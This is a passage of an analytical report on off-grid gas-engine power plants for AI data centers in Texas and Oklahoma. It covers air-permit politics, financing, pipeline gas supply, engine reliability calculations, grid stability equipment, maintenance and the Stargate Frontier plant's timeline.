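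Abbott's September letter had told TCEQ to wait for the review, but TCEQ resumed issuing permits when ERCOT had only collected the answers. According to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), 93% of 465 projects had replied by early November, but ERCOT wasn't due to report its findings until 10 December. Public Citizen complained that TCEQ was issuing permits without showing communities the results or explaining how it would use them, and called on its commissioners to resign.

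TCEQ permitted about 5 GW of gas plants for data centers in the first week, including the expanded VoltaGrid plant in Shackelford County. Data centers in Texas then had permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power, but only about 3 GW of that was running or under construction. Thomas expected permits for another 4 to 8 GW before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. The higher figure depends on a 16 December vote on opponents' requests for hearings on a Chevron plant for Microsoft.

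Hinojosa has promised to pause approvals until the legislature passes new protections for residents. Twin Cities News Talk's *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers* (2026) lists community input, union labor requirements and an end to tax subsidies among her aims. It also reports that the pause would last only until the legislature meets, but she could not impose such a pause herself, because the legislature convenes on 12 January, a week before she takes office. The Gilmer Mirror reports that the pause would last until legislators pass new laws, which is more plausible and could mean a wait of several months.

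The new governor might find a pause harder to impose than Abbott did. Many of TCEQ's leaders are Abbott appointees who could resist an order or interpret it narrowly. The Clean Air Act's one-year deadline also limits how long the agency can refuse to decide on PSD permits. But Abbott stopped the permits with a letter, which suggests that Hinojosa could too, at least for a while.

She has said she has no power to stop data centers that already hold their permits, so developers have a strong reason to get theirs before 19 January. In early December they had about six weeks left. A standard permit that moved as fast as Misae's would take about three weeks, so an AB customer that filed promptly could still get one in time. A new PSD permit would almost certainly come too late because of the time needed for public comment and any hearing requests.

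Some companies have started work before receiving all their air permits. According to Cleanview's satellite analysis, SpaceX began installing mobile turbines at its campus near Brownsville before it had a permit. It received one in November. South of Dallas, the developer Nexus is building a campus for Anthropic that needs about 1.6 GW and will have no grid connection. Its only air permit covers 24 Everllence engines with about 490 MW of capacity, less than a third of what the campus needs. In November, construction was well underway, but the application for the rest was still pending.

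Nexus has permission to power part of its campus, but a project with engines on order and no permit could have nothing it can legally run during a pause. It might move the engines to one of the many Texas sites that have permits but no equipment. AB's modules are small enough to make this practical, but a permit applies to a particular set of machines, so TCEQ would probably have to approve the change. A new pause could also prevent that approval.

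Federal rules also exempt portable piston engines that stay on a site for less than 12 months. A developer could perhaps rent them as a stopgap, but a permanent ECOMAX plant wouldn't qualify.

Data centers that stay off the grid have so far also avoided much of Texas's regulation. Senate Bill 6, a state law from June 2025, allows ERCOT to make large grid customers cut their demand or run their own generators in an emergency. Draft rules under the law would require those customers to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $20 million for a 400 MW load. Neither requirement covers an off-grid campus. The legislature convenes in January and may reduce this advantage. The chairman of the Public Utility Commission has said the audit's results will shape new legislation, and a senior legislator plans a bill to repeal the sales tax exemption for data centers.

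### Oklahoma

Neither Abbott's orders nor Hinojosa's proposed pause applies in Oklahoma, so any part of the 2 GW built there faces less immediate political risk. The Oklahoma Department of Environmental Quality issues the permits, and the federal thresholds of 100 and 250 tons are the same as in Texas. An average AB project would also need a major-source review in Oklahoma, unless its owner accepted a cap or cleaner exhaust.

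Oklahoma may not match Misae's three weeks. Federal rules require at least 30 days of public comment on an ordinary construction permit for a smaller source. A plant can avoid that wait only if it qualifies for a state permit with terms written in advance, like Texas's. A developer with engines on order should therefore apply earlier in Oklahoma than it would have needed to in Texas before the freezes.

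Oklahoma also passed a law in 2025 that lets facilities with very high electricity demand build their own power supply, according to the public radio station KGOU. The law removes one possible obstacle for AB's customers, but it doesn't replace an air permit. A data center that owns its engines clearly fits the law's description, but a separate company that owns the plant and sells the power would need to check whether the law covers it.

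Few data centers had announced plans to use the law by August 2026. On 6 October, days after AB's announcement, *Oklahoma City data center campus invests in off-grid power plant* (Bennett-Steele, 2026) reported that Scale Datacenters was investing in an off-grid power plant for the former Chesapeake Energy campus, where it is reusing the buildings. Scale's public commitment to off-grid power makes the campus a stronger candidate for AB's Oklahoma business than the Chickasha site. But no public information connects the campus to AB, and the timing may be a coincidence.

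Witchey (2026) reported in *More data centers, more coal Emissions* that researchers at Oklahoma's two largest universities expect data centers to increase the state's power plant emissions. Witchey also reported that demand for electricity and cooling may push new data centers toward on-site plants. If that happens, Oklahoma's regulators will have to decide many more air permits, and residents may begin to contest them as Texans have.

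## From order to running power plant, 2026 to 2028

A developer with an air permit and a delivery date for its engines still has to pay for the plant, bring gas to it, connect the engines to the data center and keep enough of them running. Titus and Conduit both expect to have plants operating in 2027. The closest comparison is VoltaGrid's plant in Shackelford County, which uses the same make of engine and is about a year ahead of the projects AB announced in September.

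### Who pays first

An average AB project of 400 MW would cost about $1.1 billion, based on the Shackelford County ratio of engines to computing and Holbrook and colleagues' estimate of $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. To raise the money, the developer has to resolve a deadlock in which lenders, tenants and equipment makers each wait for someone else to commit.

This circular dependency is easiest to break when the tenant signs early. In December 2026 the power company Vistra, the oil producer Diamondback Energy and Helix Digital Infrastructure formed a venture to supply 486 MW to a data center at Bryant Ranch, near Midland, Texas. According to EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (2026), an unnamed AI lab had already signed definitive power agreements for the first phase. The ERock order that Proctor reported a day later is evidently for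 the same campus, since the capacity matches.

A rich tenant can also buy the generators itself. Anthropic did so in a $3.4 billion deal, which Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, describes as the largest purchase of generating equipment by an AI company.

Other tenants hire an "energy-as-a-service" company, which owns the plant and sells its output under a long contract with guaranteed capacity and uptime. VoltaGrid is the best-known example. Such a company can use rented engines and trucked gas while it builds the permanent plant, but it has to raise the capital instead of the tenant. Conduit, an independent power producer, is in a similar position with its AB modules.

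Holbrook and colleagues note that on-site power contracts usually carry heavier penalties for lateness and outages than utility contracts do. Tenants have good reason to insist on them, because a late plant can idle a building that cost several times as much. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) puts the capital cost of the site's first 140 MW building at $5.3 billion, while the power plant for 140 MW of computing would cost about $700 million at the SemiAnalysis rate. A small power developer may struggle to show that it could cover the losses from a delay.

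The $5 billion estimate may also be too low. Focal News' *Vistra, Diamondback and KKR's Helix Plan $2.3B Gas-Fired AI Data Center Campus* (2026) puts the cost of the Bryant Ranch venture at $2.3 billion, or about $4,700 per kilowatt of generation, compared with $2,700 for the 400 MW AB example. Focal News says the venture will also build a data center, but $2.3 billion would barely pay for the buildings. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts an empty data center with its electrical and cooling systems at $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. It also quotes Crusoe's chief executive as saying his company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants. Some of that difference may come from the buildings, but an AB customer that budgets only $5 billion per gigawatt for power has little room for error.

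### Getting gas to the engines

At full output, AB's 2 GW would burn about 0.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or 80 million for an average project of 400 MW. At an illustrative $4 per million Btu, fuel for a project that size would cost about $118 million a year, and every $1 increase would add $29 million. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that Anthropic named fuel price shocks and pipeline constraints among the risks in the filing for its planned stock market listing.

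A pipeline near the site doesn't guarantee supply. Under a firm transport contract, the pipeline company reserves space for a maximum daily quantity between named points, sometimes with a minimum delivery pressure. Interruptible transport is cheaper, but the pipeline company can cut it when firm customers need the space, most often in cold weather, when homes and power stations burn more gas. An off-grid data center that relied on interruptible transport could then lose the fuel for all its engines.

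The Hubbard campus has a contract with the pipeline company Energy Transfer for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to supply about 750 MW of engines. AB's engines use about the same amount of gas per megawatt, so a 400 MW project that needed to supply 350 MW at any moment would have to contract for about 70 million cubic feet a day.

Firm transport reserves pipeline capacity but doesn't include the gas itself, so the owner also needs a supply contract. Even with both, the power plant may not get gas in an extreme freeze. In February 2021, cold weather shut down Texas gas wells and processing plants just as demand peaked.

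A plant can guard against losing its pipeline gas with a second pipeline, stored liquefied gas, or backup generators that burn another fuel. AB's spark-ignited engines can't switch to diesel. Trucks could replace a pipeline only briefly, because 350 MW of engines would need about 85 tanker loads of liquefied gas a day, at 10,000 gallons each.

Many sites also need a new branch line. A developer building one within Texas deals mainly with the Railroad Commission, which regulates pipelines. Trailblazer Infrastructure, which is developing a site in Sweetwater, has budgeted $120 million for 31 miles. The owner of a private line cannot force landowners to sell, so one refusal can mean a new route.

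Pipelines that need federal approval take longer. In Louisiana, an Energy Transfer subsidiary has scheduled 19 months from its federal filing to first gas for a branch of only 13 miles. On the same schedule, an AB customer that filed for a similar line in December 2026 would receive gas in July 2028. The pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico was due in August 2026. The pipeline company now gives a date of February 2027, and Holbrook and colleagues expect gas in April or May.

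### How many engines to count on

A 400 MW site would have about 120 ECOMAX modules of 3.33 MW. If each is available 95% of the time and fails independently, 114 would be able to run on average, but a data center needs to know how many it can rely on almost all the time. The American grid's average availability of 99.93% is a reasonable target.

The chance that at least k modules are available is:

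P(at least k) = the sum, for j from k to 120, of C(120, j) × 0.95^j × 0.05^(120 − j)

Here C(120, j) is the number of ways to choose j modules out of 120. The formula gives a 99.90% chance that at least 106 modules are available, which is just short of the target, and a 99.97% chance that at least 105 are. The owner can therefore count on 105 modules, or 350 MW of the 400 MW installed.

The result depends more on the modules than on the target.

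| Availability of each module | Firm capacity 99% of the time | Firm capacity 99.93% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 111 modules, 370 MW | 109 modules, 363 MW |
| 95% | 108 modules, 360 MW | 105 modules, 350 MW |
| 90% | 100 modules, 333 MW | 96 modules, 320 MW |

A tenant that accepts 99% saves the owner only a few modules. A drop in each module's availability from 95% to 90% costs nine.

Small engines greatly increase the capacity the owner can count on. Twenty 20 MW engines with the same 95% availability would also total 400 MW, but the owner could count on only 15 of them, or 300 MW.

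In the AB example, installed capacity exceeds firm capacity by 14%. Pandey and colleagues estimated a similar margin, 10% to 17%, for the Shackelford County plant as VoltaGrid first planned it, with 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing. Most of the other extra capacity was for cooling at peak times. VoltaGrid's first permit application listed a smaller reserve, with 197 engines for primary power and 13 for backup, according to Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid*. If all 197 had to run at full output and each engine was available 95% of the time, 13 spares would be too few about a sixth of the time. VoltaGrid presumably meant to run the primary engines below full output, which would give it more reserve than the 13 backup engines alone.

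The calculation is optimistic because engines at one site don't fail independently. They share a gas supply, control software, transformers and weather. A change in gas composition can make every engine more prone to knock, the uncontrolled ignition that damages pistons, and force the controls to cut output across the plant. An extremely hot day affects all the cooling radiators at once.

The 99.93% target allows about six hours of outage a year, and independent engine failures use up nearly three of them in the 105-module case. A single four-hour interruption of the gas supply would push the total over that limit, and spare engines would not help during the interruption. Smaller shared faults would also reduce capacity. If the 120 modules were in ten blocks, each behind one transformer, a transformer failure would take out 12 modules. With the usual six also down, 102 modules would remain,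 with a capacity of 340 MW.

Operators, however, choose when to do routine service, so they can avoid having many engines out of service at once during a heat wave. They can't schedule around a broken pipeline or a software fault.

### Changes in demand within a second

The thousands of chips training an AI model calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so their combined demand for power rises and falls, sometimes several times a second. COMPASS projects that training will account for nearly 80% of the electricity AI uses in data centers by 2030, so many on-site plants will have to handle these swings.

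When demand jumps, the generators become harder to turn and the engines slow slightly. At first, the extra energy comes from the spinning parts, whose resistance to changes in speed is called inertia. The controls detect the drop in speed and admit more gas. But a lean-burn engine also needs more air, and its turbocharger takes time to speed up. Adding too much gas before the air arrives causes knock, while adding too little leaves the mixture too weak to burn reliably.

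How fast the frequency falls in those first moments depends on the size of the jump and on the inertia:

change in Hz per second = 60 × (jump in demand / running capacity) / (2 × H)

H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning parts could supply the plant's full output. With an illustrative H of 1 second, a 35 MW jump in demand at a plant with 350 MW running would make the frequency fall at 3 Hz per second. It would drop 1 Hz in a third of a second, too soon for the turbochargers to help much. On the Texas grid, with tens of thousands of megawatts running, the same jump would barely change the frequency. Large frequency deviations can trip breakers and shut down the computers.

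Pandey and colleagues compare three kinds of equipment that can steady an on-site plant.

| Equipment | How it works | What it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous condenser | A large electrical machine spins freely, with no engine driving it | Inertia, voltage support and current during short circuits | Stores energy for seconds only |
| Flywheel | A heavy wheel turns with a motor that doubles as a generator | Real power for 5 to 30 seconds | Too little energy for a longer outage |
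| Battery | Electronics control the flow of power in and out | Very fast power, typically for 2 to 4 hours | Little extra current during short circuits |

VoltaGrid uses synchronous condensers with flywheels attached. ABB, the Swiss electrical company that makes them, announced orders for 27 and expected the first to be operating by April 2026 (ABB, 2025). It later announced orders for another 35 (ABB, 2026). In the example above, condensers that doubled the plant's stored energy would make the frequency fall half as fast, giving the engines twice as long to respond. The condensers don't remove the swing, and neither ABB nor VoltaGrid has published measurements from a large AI campus.

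Batteries can absorb swings in demand before they reach the engines and cover the gap while a spare engine starts. If a 40 MW block failed and its replacements took five minutes to start, the batteries would have to deliver only 3.3 megawatt-hours. Replacing a 350 MW plant through a six-hour gas outage would take 2,100 megawatt-hours. Liberty Energy reported that its clients' batteries average half the capacity of their engines, a ratio that would give a 400 MW site 200 MW of batteries. At typical storage times, those batteries could easily cover the failed block but would hold far too little energy to cover the gas outage.

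During a short circuit, engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their rated current, while the electronics on batteries and fuel cells limit them to about 1.2 to 2 times. Breakers trip in response to this surge of current. An AB plant with most of its engines running should be able to trip its own breakers, so it needs condensers mainly for inertia and voltage.

### Electrical equipment, electricians and overhauls

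Power from the engines reaches the computers through transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, the breakers and conductors that connect or isolate each part of the plant. Manufacturers often install switchgear and controls in a prefabricated building called an eHouse. Holbrook and colleagues believe that this equipment is becoming as serious a constraint as the generators. Data centers use much of the same equipment inside their own buildings, so a campus with its own power plant has to compete for enough to supply both.

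Engine plants need electricians and millwrights, the mechanics who install and align heavy machinery. The data centers next door are hiring electricians too, who already account for about 30% of the hours worked on a data center site. SemiAnalysis estimates a shortage of 288,000 workers in 2027. Engine plants don't need boilermakers, who are essential for large combined-cycle plants and number only 10,200 in the United States.

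Factory assembly is a strength of AB's product. SemiAnalysis estimates that moving mechanical and electrical work into a factory cuts on-site labor by 63% and licensed electricians' hours by 85%. An AB project will save less than that because the buyer still has to connect 120 modules to gas, cooling and high-voltage equipment.

Once the plant opens, the large number of engines makes maintenance a burden. Pandey and colleagues assume a minor service every 2,000 running hours. If each module runs for 8,000 hours a year, technicians at a 120-module site would perform 480 services a year, or about nine a week. For 600 modules, they would perform 2,400 a year.

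Larger jobs come at longer intervals. Caterpillar plans work on the top of the engine, including the cylinder heads, after 20,000 hours and a major overhaul after 80,000. Jenbacher packages need major work after 60,000 or 80,000 hours, which is 7.5 to 10 years at 8,000 hours a year. If all 120 engines started in the same few months, they would all need overhauls at about the same time. At one overhaul a week, the work would take more than two years, so the operator would have to overhaul some engines early or run some for more hours than others from the beginning.

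Poor maintenance has already caused trouble at turbine plants. Latitude Media reported in October, anecdotally and without numbers, that power companies and contractors were getting more calls from data center developers whose turbines had broken down and who had no maintenance staff. AB sells maintenance with its modules, as it did to Conduit, so customers don't have to learn the work themselves, but it has yet to maintain plants of this size.

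### The Stargate Frontier plant

The Shackelford County campus, called Stargate Frontier, will have ten buildings with 140 MW of computing each. It has no public plan to connect to the grid. VoltaGrid's first air permit covered 210 engines and 709 MW, enough for about three buildings at the plant's original ratio of engines to computing. The current permit, from 19 November 2026, allows 620 engines and 2,582 MW.

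Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* divides that total into up to 250 J620s at 3.22 MW each and up to 370 J624s at 4.80 MW each, in ten power blocks. INNIO rates the J624 at only 4.477 MW on its product page. At that rating, the same fleet would produce about 2,460 MW, so the permitted total probably overstates what the engines can deliver. The engine counts are also maximums, so VoltaGrid could install fewer.

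The plant also has 20 diesel engines for a "black start", which means restarting after a complete shutdown with no outside power. The diesels, which total about 30 MW, run the pumps, fans and controls that the first gas engines need. Those engines then power the equipment for the next ones, and the operator reconnects the computers in stages. Any off-grid AB plant will need its own way to restart without outside power.

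By early December, nobody had publicly confirmed that the Frontier plant had begun supplying power, so it has no operating record. Estimates of when it will start differ by about a year.

| Source | Estimated start |
|---|---|
| Vantage and Oracle | First building in the second half of 2026 |
| Cleanview, from April satellite images | Late 2026 to the second quarter of 2027 |
| Epoch AI, July 2026 | First building in August 2027, last in November 2028 |
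| Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 | "Imminently" |

The estimates partly measure different things. Epoch AI takes the completion date in state building filings, which is February 2027 for the first building, and adds six months for installing and testing equipment. Some computers could start earlier. Cleanview saw no generators on the site in April and based its estimate on the neighboring Abilene campus, where Crusoe took 15 months to open the first 200 MW. Thomas reported in November that construction was well underway, citing a satellite image from 18 October. "Imminently" now looks premature, and first power seems most likely in the first half of 2027.

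INNIO announced the engine order for the plant in October 2025. If first power arrives between December 2026 and August 2027, it will have taken 14 to 22 months from that announcement. Pandey and colleagues gave 15 to 24 months as the usual lead time for gas engines. At the Frontier pace, a new AB project would get first power between late 2027 and mid-2028, counting from AB's September 2026 announcement. It would be later if AB has no engine slots in 2027, and full output could take another year or more.

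On-site generation hasn't always been faster than grid power. Cleanview found that a rival data center reached 1 GW on grid power in March 2026, when Stargate had about a fifth as much capacity.

### When the grid arrives, or demand falls

Grid power could reach some of these campuses soon after their engines start. Bryant Ranch is due to open in the fourth quarter of 2027 and could get a grid connection of up to 800 MW as early as 2029. Liberty Energy and its partner PowerBridge plan to start a West Texas campus in late 2027 with more than 300 MW of their own generation and could connect it to the grid in 2028.

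The change may already have begun at Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data center. Elon Musk said on 29 November that the site was getting almost 1 GW more through a 500,000-volt link to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federally owned utility. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that the utility has confirmed neither the amount nor a date, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. The site also has approval for a permanent 1.2 GW turbine plant across the state line in Mississippi, and xAI may want both the plant and the grid link if the campus keeps growing.

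The owner of an AB plant could keep running it after getting a grid connection, because the engines are already paid for. Fuel costs about $34 per megawatt-hour at $4 gas. Assuming another $10 for maintenance, running the plant would cost $44 per megawatt-hour, about half the price Fowlie cites for grid supply. But part of a grid bill is fixed charges, which the customer pays however little power it uses. If half of a $90 grid price were fixed, running the engines would save only $45 in grid charges, and the choice would depend on the gas price that month.

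The owner could also keep the engines as backup, in place of the diesel generators that most data centers buy. Not having to buy those generators would offset some of the engines' cost. Batteries would power the computers while the engines started.

The AB plants could also sell power to the grid if their connections allow exports. ERCOT has placed conditions on data centers that take power from existing grid plants. In two arrangements approved by May 2026, those plants had to be able to return their full output to the grid within 30 minutes of being told to. The state law on such arrangements covers only plants that were already supplying the grid in September 2025, so it wouldn't apply to new AB engines.

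A fall in demand for computing would be harder on the owner. If the tenant has agreed to pay for capacity even when it goes unused, the tenant bears the loss for as long as it stays solvent. Otherwise, the owner can shut down some of the plant's engines, and with 120 of them it can reduce output in small steps without losing much efficiency.

It could also sell them. AB's modules can be moved in blocks, but foundations, pipelines and high-voltage equipment stay behind. At the 400 MW project, about $370 million of the $1.1 billion total cost is in modules that could be moved. Resale prices for turbines are high now because new ones are scarce, but they could fall quickly if many data centers sold at once. During an earlier boom, GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, but orders dried up for several years after the dot-com crash and the collapse of Enron.

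AB's traditional customers, such as hospitals, greenhouses and factories, could take some of the surplus because they can use the heat that a data center wastes. But AB has been installing only about 117 plants a year worldwide. At one module per plant, 600 used modules would meet all that demand for five years.
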